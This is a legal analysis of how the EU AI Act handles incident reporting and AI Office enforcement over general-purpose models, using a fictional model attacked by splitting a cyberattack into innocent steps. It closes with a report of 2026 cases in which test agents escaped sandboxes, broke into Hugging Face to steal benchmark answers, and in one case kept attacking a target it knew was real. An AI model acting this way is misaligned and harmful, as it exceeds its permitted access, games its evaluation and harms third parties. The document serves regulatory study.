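An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider largely controls when that happens, and the Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident. The AI Office could therefore receive updates every four weeks for many months before it gets a full root-cause analysis.

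If the criminal had attacked a second laboratory in the same way during the reporting period, Halvorsen could have covered both attacks in one series of reports, but the deadlines for the first attack would still have applied.

### How an incident leads back to testing

Measure 9.2 requires the provider to investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident to inform its risk assessment. Several other measures then determine how much of its earlier work the provider must repeat.

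Under Measure 1.2, an incident can lead the provider to test more widely or repeat the full assessment, just as a worrying result at a trigger point can. The provider must also consider incidents and near misses when it identifies systemic risks, and use its information about incidents when it estimates how likely and severe those risks are. Halvorsen might conclude that it had underestimated the chance of an attack through another company's app.

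A provider has to review its Safety and Security Framework early if incidents or near misses probably indicate that the risks from at least one of its models are unacceptable. Halvorsen's framework relies on cyber filters for models that reach tier 2, and the criminal got past them. Halvorsen therefore has to examine whether the filters are suitable for that tier and whether it applied them as promised. If it changes the framework, it has to send the AI Office the new version with a list of the changes.

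The threshold for updating the Model Report is different. Something must have "materially undermined" the provider's case for the model's safety. Measure 7.6 gives serious incidents and near misses as examples. The more sensible reading is that an incident requires an update only if it weakens the provider's case, since the examples illustrate the general rule stated before them. Because the examples carry no further condition, a literal reading could require an update after every incident. If a user ignored a correct warning from Tern and damaged a machine, Halvorsen's case would probably be unaffected. The laboratory attack clearly weakens it.

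Halvorsen therefore has to repeat the full assessment. It restricts computer control on 29 November and tests Tern again in December and January, using attacks that the testers divide into small steps. It can introduce the restriction before the new assessment is complete because the incident, not a deliberate change to the model, triggered the update.

The AI Office receives the revised safety case on 7 February, 73 days after the first incident report. If the Office accepted a further delay of 15 business days, the full version could arrive as late as 28 February, with an interim version in the meantime. Until then, the Office has a Model Report that the incident has probably made unreliable, and Tern can stay on sale as long as Halvorsen judges the remaining risk acceptable.

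Incidents can also affect models that were not involved. If Halvorsen had used a comparison with Tern to justify skipping outside cyber tests for a later model, the attack could remove that justification, because Tern might no longer qualify as a safe reference model.

A competitor with a similar model may have to update its own Model Report, but only if it learns what happened. Halvorsen's report goes to the AI Office, not to other companies. The AI Office could warn them, though Commitment 9 doesn't require it to send them any information. Under Measure 2.1, signatories have to consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them.

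### Whether the definition fits

The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI *systems*, but it can still cover incidents involving a model, because a model can do little until someone connects it to an interface or other software. The laboratory attack involved a system, Pellworth's agent. The agent did not have to malfunction, since the definition covers any incident that leads to one of the four listed kinds of harm. The difficult cases are those with no obvious system, such as the theft of a model's weights, and those where the system exists only inside the developer's laboratory.

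The Code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but such a breach is not among the Act's four kinds of harm. The Code's glossary also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. On a narrow reading, a breach is therefore reportable only if it also leads to one of those harms. Halvorsen would then have had nothing to report until 30 November, when it learned about the patient in intensive care. Its deadline would have been 15 December instead of 28 November, if the 15 days run from 30 November.

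The broader reading fits the Code better, because the drafters would have had little reason to create a five-day deadline for breaches if the ordinary categories already covered them. But the Code cannot extend the Act, and a signatory that reported a breach late could argue that it had no legal duty to report it at all. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question, because it leaves out reports about models.

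### Proving that the model caused the harm

The Code, like the Act, covers indirect harm, so Halvorsen has to consider two causal links. Halvorsen's logs make it likely that Tern carried out the attack. Whether the attack put the patient in intensive care is less certain, because a doctor might conclude that the patient would have needed it anyway.

Halvorsen should still report the attack even if it argues that the criminal could have used another model, or no AI at all, because Tern was involved in this one. The availability of alternatives matters for the risk assessment, which considers how much danger Tern adds. The Code's low standard of proof is sensible here because the provider often knows too little at the time of the first report to settle the cause, and the AI Office would lose weeks if it had to wait.

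The quality of the later analysis is a bigger concern. The OECD's reporting framework lets the reporter mark an AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor and choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. The Code provides only for an open-ended description of the root cause. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. Two providers could describe the same failure so differently that the AI Office would not recognise it as one problem.

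Some providers will also lack evidence. Halvorsen runs Tern on its own servers and keeps logs, but a company that lets anyone download its model's weights may never see the requests, because other people run the model on their own machines. It can still report what victims, the police or the press have found out.

### Near misses

Suppose that on 12 October, a month before the laboratory attack, another customer had used small, innocent-looking steps to get Tern to attack a water company, and the attack had failed only because a password had expired. Halvorsen would not have had to file an incident report for this near miss.

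Halvorsen would have had to consider the attempt in its risk assessment and, if it undermined the case for Tern's safety, to update the Model Report. The AI Office might then have learned about the attempt from the update it received by 15 November. If Halvorsen had decided that the attempt did not undermine that case, the AI Office might have heard of it only after the laboratory attack, as a pattern under item 9, and possibly as late as the final report on 31 March 2028, more than five months after the attempt.

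Other high-risk industries systematically collect information about near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues note that no comparable, widely adopted system exists for AI. Supporters of wider reporting argue that it would reveal dangers before anyone is hurt. The main objection is that companies and regulators would have to process many more reports, most about minor events. This objection is weak for a near miss that forces a provider to reassess its model, because the provider has already done most of the work.

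California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, goes slightly further than the Act. Even if nobody has been harmed, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But SB 53 does not cover near misses in general, and the attempt on the water company would probably not have qualified.

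### App makers who see the harm first

Pellworth knew about the attack five days before Halvorsen did. Article 73, the Act's reporting duty for systems, covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary IT-support agent is not on the high-risk list. Pellworth therefore had no duty under the Act to report the attack to a regulator or to Halvorsen. If it had blocked the account and told no one, the five-day reporting period would not have begun until Halvorsen learned of the attack another way.

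The information gaps between the companies that make models, those that turn them into products and those that use the products are likely to grow as companies build more agents on other companies' models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen these existing gaps, which it calls a "many hands" problem, and concludes that duties based on disclosure by providers do not adequately address it.

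Better monitoring by model providers would help only in part, because an app maker or a customer may be the only one who can see that an ordinary-looking request caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Model providers could require app makers to notify them of incidents as a condition of using the model. The Code's recitals mention agreements to share information with downstream companies, but Commitment 9 does not require such a clause. A provider may have little incentive to ask for one, because the more it learns, the more it has to report. The AI Office can counter this by checking how signatories look for incidents, as well as reading their reports.

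### What the public learns

The Code does not require the AI Office or providers to publish incident reports or the number of reports. Its rules on public summaries cover only frameworks and Model Reports, and Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to treat the information that signatories send it as confidential. The AI Office does not seem to have published how many reports it has received or what was in them. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed root-cause analysis could show criminals how to get past a filter. A yearly count by type of harm would carry little of that risk and would let outsiders see whether companies are reporting at all.

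## What allows the AI Office to examine a model

On 30 November 2027, when the hospital announces that a patient spent a week in intensive care, the AI Office has two documents about the fictional model Tern. In the Model Report, Halvorsen argues that Tern's cyber safeguards work. In the incident report, the company says that a criminal got past them. The Office could ask Halvorsen to explain, test Tern itself, or leave the matter to the company, which has to reassess the model anyway. The AI Act does not require the Office to test Tern.

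The Commission's powers over model providers are in Articles 88 to 94, and its power to fine them is in Article 101.

| Provision | What it allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 89 | The AI Office monitors providers, including whether they follow the Code of Practice; companies that build on a model may complain | None for monitoring; a complaint must give the facts, the provisions concerned and reasons |
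| Article 90 | The scientific panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert | The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for systemic risk |
| Article 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | The provider must already keep the documents under Articles 53 and 55, or the Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
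| Article 92 | The AI Office evaluates a model | The Office has consulted the AI Board, which represents the member states, and has one of two grounds: insufficient information about compliance, or systemic risk |
| Article 93 | The Commission requests measures, up to withdrawal of the model | The measures are "necessary and appropriate"; a request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
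| Article 101 | The Commission fines a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, mishandled a request for information, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation |

The Commission does not have to use these powers in order. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act without testing the model, and it can request documents, access or measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. A provider that refuses one of these requests risks a fine for refusing.

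### Who can bring a problem to the Office

Under Recital 162, the AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, after its monitoring, or when a national authority asks. Article 88 lets national authorities ask if the request is necessary and proportionate for their work. A national authority examining Pellworth's IT-support agent could therefore ask the Commission to look into Tern.

That route needs a working national authority. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list of them covered eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

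Article 89 gives a right of complaint to downstream providers, which are companies such as Pellworth that build AI systems on someone else's model. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026 and describes it in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Pellworth would have to identify itself, show that it qualifies and allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55. It would have to argue that Halvorsen had assessed the risk badly or protected the model poorly, not just that the filters had failed. Pellworth knows little about Halvorsen's risk assessment or how it protected the model.

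It might also be afraid to complain. Uuk (2026) warned in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, that a provider could retaliate by worsening access, raising prices or ending the service. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but its procedural rules do not include the express protection of the complainant's identity that Uuk recommended.

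The hospital and its patient have no equivalent right. Individuals and organisations can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not for breaches of the model rules. The Office does not supervise Pellworth's agent, because Pellworth did not make the model inside it. The hospital could still write to the Office informally, and the Office could act on its own initiative.

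The Commission also runs an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists it alongside the two complaint channels. For models, it may be the most useful of the three, because an engineer at Halvorsen could reveal an incident the company had decided not to report, or test results that contradict its Model Report.

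However, the tool is for reporting violations, and Halvorsen broke no rule by not disclosing its April test result. An anonymous whistleblower could also be identified easily if only five people attended the meeting they describe.

### Asking the provider first

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls informal technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

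A formal request under Article 91 puts more pressure on a provider. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. One set covered safety, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents' escapes during tests that summer, and in December it was still assessing their replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

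In Tern's case, the Office could ask whether Halvorsen's testers had ever split an attack into small, innocent-looking steps. It could also request the evaluation records that Halvorsen must keep, including the April result. If the records showed that nobody had tried the method, the Office might have enough to allege a breach without running any tests.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 allows an evaluation for either of two purposes:

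- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient";
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert about a concrete risk.

The article mentions neither serious incidents nor test results, and because it says "may", the Office can decline even when a ground exists.

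The compliance ground requires the Office to ask for information first. The Office could evaluate Tern if Halvorsen sent a vague answer about its testing. Complete records would make this ground hard to use, even if they were alarming.

The systemic-risk ground has no such preliminary step. The words "in particular" introduce the alert as an example, so an incident report or a test result can also give the Office reason to investigate. It is less clear whether the risk exists at EU level, since the criminal attacked one laboratory. The Office could reasonably argue that the same trick might work against any customer of any company that builds on Tern.

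A bad test result can also lead the Office to examine a model. If Halvorsen reports that Tern completed 38% of simulated attacks before safeguards were added, the Office may check whether the safeguards hold, or it may accept the company's own figure of 2% with them in place.

This discretion is defensible because evaluations need scarce specialists, and many incidents have causes that more testing would not clarify. The Code also requires providers to retest a model themselves if an incident undermines its safety case. If every report triggered an evaluation, the evaluations would probably be shallow, and providers might be tempted to report less.

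The Act leaves the Office free not to test a model. It also does not require the Office to decide by any date whether a report about a model warrants a test, or to explain a decision to do nothing. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the Office had read Halvorsen's report closely or filed it unread. A qualified alert at least obliges the Office to make a decision.

### How the scientific panel issues a qualified alert

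The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel's work, lets members start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative.

To issue the alert, the panel needs a simple majority of all its members, or 31 votes when every seat is filled. Its rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object in time.

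Under Article 90, an alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel adds anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. An alert can also concern a model that seems to meet the criteria for systemic risk but has not been classified as having it. Article 92 does not list this kind of alert as a reason for an evaluation, presumably because the next step is to classify the model.

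The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It has to inform the AI Board before acting. If it acts, three panel members are appointed to advise on the measures. If it does not, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to give reasons. (It must give reasons when it refuses a request from the panel for information.)

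Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Recital 163 sounds stronger, since it refers to alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals are not binding. A single letter requesting documents would count as a measure.

The two-week deadline can also move later if the Office asks the panel for more information. Suppose the panel sends an alert about Tern on 6 December 2027. The Office should decide by 20 December. If it asks for more information on 17 December and the panel replies on 10 January, the alert counts as complete only then, and the Office has until 24 January. By then, Halvorsen would be a week from finishing its own reassessment. There is no limit on how often the Office can ask.

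### What the panel can see when it votes

The panel has no automatic access to Model Reports or incident reports. To obtain a provider's documents, it has to go through a procedure with several conditions:

1. The panel needs a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task.
2. At least a third of the members, or 20 on a full panel, must authorise the rapporteur to ask.
3. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
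4. The Office decides within two weeks of a complete request, and may refuse.
5. If it agrees, the Commission may request the information from the provider. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the reply, for a limited time.

This procedure is poorly suited to alerts. Members can begin an alert themselves, but the Commission appoints rapporteurs, so a group that starts one on its own may have nobody entitled to ask for documents. Even if it has a rapporteur, as many as 57 of the 60 members would vote without having seen the evidence. The regulation does not specify how much those who have seen it may tell the others, and all members are bound by confidentiality.

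The panel can also hold hearings with outside experts and companies if at least three members want one. The participants and conclusions become public, so hearings are poorly suited to discussing how to defeat a cyber filter.

In practice, the panel will often rely on published research, news reports and its members' own tests of models that anyone can use. In Tern's case, it might learn of the attack from the hospital's announcement, if the hospital mentioned AI. It would probably not know about the 38% and would have no way of knowing about the failed attack on the water company in October.

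The only trigger that Article 92 names therefore comes from a body that usually knows less than the AI Office. An alert is still useful when the Office has the facts but is slow to act, or when outside researchers find something the provider missed. It is, however, an unreliable way to turn a confidential incident report into an evaluation.

### What the Office can get access to

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, specifies that the European Commission can request access to the model's weights and the servers that host it, as well as to the programming interface and source code. The Commission can also request the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

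Each access decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline, and the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot offer access that is too slow for serious testing.

Uuk supported this breadth because some dangers can't be detected through an ordinary interface. He cited the AI testing organisation METR, which said its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. He also wanted an explicit right to test a model both with and without its safeguards. The regulation does not mention this, but it forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Refusing to provide a version without filters could well be such a constraint if the Office wanted to know the most dangerous things Tern can do.

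CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, called the access "unlimited" and disproportionate. It wanted the programming interface to be the preferred method, with any access to a model as a last resort. The Commission kept the wide list but added a requirement that access suit the evaluation's objectives. This is close to what AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had requested, judging by PPC Land (2026).

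The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, a company could watch the tests and adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe objected that companies need logs to meet their cybersecurity duties under Article 55, and proposed controlled test environments instead. The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging. The final text dropped "and remove", and lets the Commission order logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

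The companies' objection is weak when evaluators test a model through an interface, because the worst outcome is a gap in the records. It is stronger when evaluators handle the weights, because a provider without logs could struggle to trace a leak that happened during the evaluation.

### Who carries out the tests

If the Commission appoints independent experts, it can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, through a procedure under the EU's financial rules, or directly from the scientific panel.

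When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. Experts must also declare their interests.

Uuk wanted to ban experts from having any current ties to model providers, including research funding and free computing power, and from joining a provider for 12 months after serving. He suggested leniency on past ties until August 2028, because so few people are qualified, and stricter rules after that. The Commission adopted the declarations and the power to dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt, but not the bans.

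Providers gained a limited right to object to an expert. CCIA Europe had asked for a formal right, arguing that a provider may know about an expert's links to competitors. Providers can now submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

CCIA Europe also opposed choosing experts from the scientific panel, because the people who raised an alarm could then be the ones to test whether it was justified. The Commission kept this option. The 2025 regulation on the panel covers only the reverse problem, where the evaluation could compromise an expert's work on the panel. In that case, another member takes over that work.

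### Restricting a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. This provision oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties to test models, report incidents and protect weights. If Halvorsen failed to report the attack, the Commission could fine it but could not use this provision to request compliance.

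The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk, such as better filters, only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Read literally, the article sets no such condition for requesting that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the Commission could ask for Tern's removal from the market without an evaluation. A court would probably still expect strong evidence that withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate", and an evaluation is the obvious way to get it.

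A negotiated solution may be quicker. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue about measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Halvorsen has already limited computer control to customers with verified identities, and the Commission could make that restriction legally binding.

The 2026 regulation also allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before the Commission opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The provider must also appear at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement).

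An incident report could have its fastest effect through an interim order, because the Commission does not need to complete an evaluation first. But the order requires an infringement, so if Halvorsen tested Tern properly, reported on time and was still outwitted, the Commission would have no basis for issuing it, however dangerous the weakness.

CCIA Europe wanted the power deleted. It argued that the AI Act and EU market surveillance law allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create new powers. Uuk wanted the Commission to be able to use the power after opening proceedings as well. The Commission left the power essentially as drafted.

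The legal objection is serious because the Act authorises the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and "procedural safeguards" for fines, and an emergency ban is hard to describe as either. An order also differs from a request, which weakens the Commission's possible reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction and that the regulation only makes this faster. The first provider to receive such an order will have good reason to challenge it in court.

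### Fines and reopened cases

Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. It must also take account of commitments made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

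If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings, but it can reopen them. The regulation gives four examples of reasons:

- measures that the Commission requested have not worked;
- the provider has broken binding commitments;
- the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly at EU level.

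The draft allowed reopening "at any time". CCIA Europe asked the Commission to allow it only when there was significant new evidence. The Commission removed "at any time" but kept the list open-ended. A new incident could fit either of the last two examples. If the Commission had closed a case on Tern in October 2027 based on Halvorsen's test results, the laboratory attack could justify reopening it.

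The consultation, which ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026, also covered several smaller points.

| Point | What commenters asked for | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe: four weeks instead of the draft's 14 days, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, with extensions on request |
| Length of the answer | CCIA Europe: exceptions to the 50-page limit | 50 pages, not counting annexes |
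| Complainant's views before the Commission closes a case | Uuk: keep this right; CCIA Europe: leave it to the Commission | Kept |
| Length of evaluations | Uuk: match it to the model's complexity and risk | No rule |
| Publication of results | Uuk: publish redacted summaries | No rule |
| Penalties that accumulate until a provider complies | Uuk: set out the grounds, procedure and maximum | Mentioned, but without these details |

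The lack of a rule requiring publication matters most for the link between incidents and evaluations. The Office could test Tern after the attack, find its safeguards adequate or inadequate, and share the result only with Halvorsen and other authorities.

### Whether the Office has the capacity

The Commission says it has set up "the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. The statement includes no figures for technical staff or evaluation contracts, so it is hard to judge how many models the Office could test in a year, or how quickly it could begin after an incident.

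The AI Office has to read Model Reports, process replies from the dozens of companies it wrote to in August, and supervise certain AI systems under Articles 75 to 75d. Outside experts can help, but there are few of them, and the Office has to compete for them with the companies it supervises. The 60 panel members also advise national authorities on request.

These limits make the Office more likely to choose small, targeted tests. It could check Halvorsen's new safeguards without repeating the full assessment. A few specialists could try attacks divided into small steps through Tern's ordinary interface and compare their success rate with the figure in Halvorsen's updated report. Access to the weights and an unfiltered version would matter more if the results conflicted or the evaluators suspected sandbagging.

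## The AI agents that escaped their tests in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice. The disclosures led to formal questions from the AI Office and to a dispute over whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

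### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models carry out advanced cyberattacks. To find the limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI tested versions that refused fewer cyber requests and ran them without the filters that protect its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), the attack involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release.

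The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that the test machines used to install packages, and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark, broke in and took the answers from its database.

OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity. Hugging Face had also detected the intrusion, and had stopped it and begun reconstructing it before the two companies spoke. OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not give the date of the company's own discovery, which is when the Code's reporting period would start.

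OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software what had happened, and it told the Commission before going public. It also began notifying the owners of other online services where its models had entered accounts using login details found on the open internet. It tightened the controls on its research infrastructure, even though this slowed research, and it deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It promised stronger safeguards and monitoring for future tests.

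These changes may not be enough. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, its expert Küsters argues that fixing one flaw no longer contains an AI system that can return to the same faulty behaviour by another route.

At first, outsiders had little independent evidence. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, wrote in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that "almost everything we know about this incident comes from the company responsible for it." On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore does not settle what OpenAI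 should have learned from the warnings in the preceding weeks.

### Claude and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. On 23 July it stopped all cyber tests and began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest dating from April.

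Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and Claude attacked three real organisations using fairly basic methods.

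The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, the most serious harm that Anthropic found.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the registry's security tools removed it.
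- An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot prove it. The company attributes the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic made the intrusions public on 30 July and promised to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its investigation tools and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also began talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

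The intrusions might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had told only the regulator. Its public statement reached a competitor within two days, whereas a confidential incident report would have done so only if the AI Office had passed it on.

### How the Commission responded

On 31 July, two days before the Commission could use its enforcement powers, senior officials said that both companies had informed it of the incidents before making them public. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally", according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

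On 18 September Google reported another case, in which a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cyber test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators when she addressed the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the experts told her that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

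Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name the recipients. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. The Commission had said it would proceed in this order, with voluntary documents first and requests for information second.

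The date of the requests is less clear than the coverage suggests, because there were probably two rounds. On 21 September Soares had already described formal requests on much the same three subjects, which the Commission sent to a wider group of companies in August. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic in October with narrower questions about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Virkkunen's remarks in Dublin may have covered both rounds.

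On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A request is not a finding that a company broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out.

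As far as is known, the Commission has therefore used only its power to request information under Article 91 in response to these incidents. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine under Article 101. The Commission has not announced an evaluation of any of the models under Article 92.

An evaluation could also be hard to arrange. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and an official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The same article reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, considers far too few.

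There is no public sign of a qualified alert either. Punto Informatico writes that the Office sent its requests on the panel's advice, but advice given at a meeting is not a qualified alert, and the Office could request information without one.

### What the companies reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Anthropic briefed the Commission, but neither has said publicly whether the company filed a formal report. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, a report on the incidents Anthropic identified on 24 July would have been due on 29 July, the day before the company disclosed them publicly. The Commission had heard from Anthropic by then or very soon after.

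OpenAI did not formally report every case. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report.

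The record on another case is contradictory. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for developers, as a noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about this on 7 September, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

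The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took Regnier to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, which would explain the difference, but the Commission has not said so publicly.

### The exclusion for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. According to Recital 25, the exclusion covers product development as well as pure science.

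Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also say that current rules do not cover research, testing or development, and that this gap leaves Europeans unprotected. Benifei nonetheless told Soares that the AI Office has strong powers over dangerous models already on the EU market.

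The Commission disagrees, but has explained its view in different ways:

- It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run.
- Regnier said that the law is enforceable from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.
- An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

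Under the first version, a company can break the law during testing even if nothing escapes, but under the other two, the Commission can act only after an escape that affects Europe. Euronews reported that the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. Anthropic has not named the organisations that Claude attacked, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's case would meet the official's condition. That may be why the Commission asked both companies about victims in the EU.

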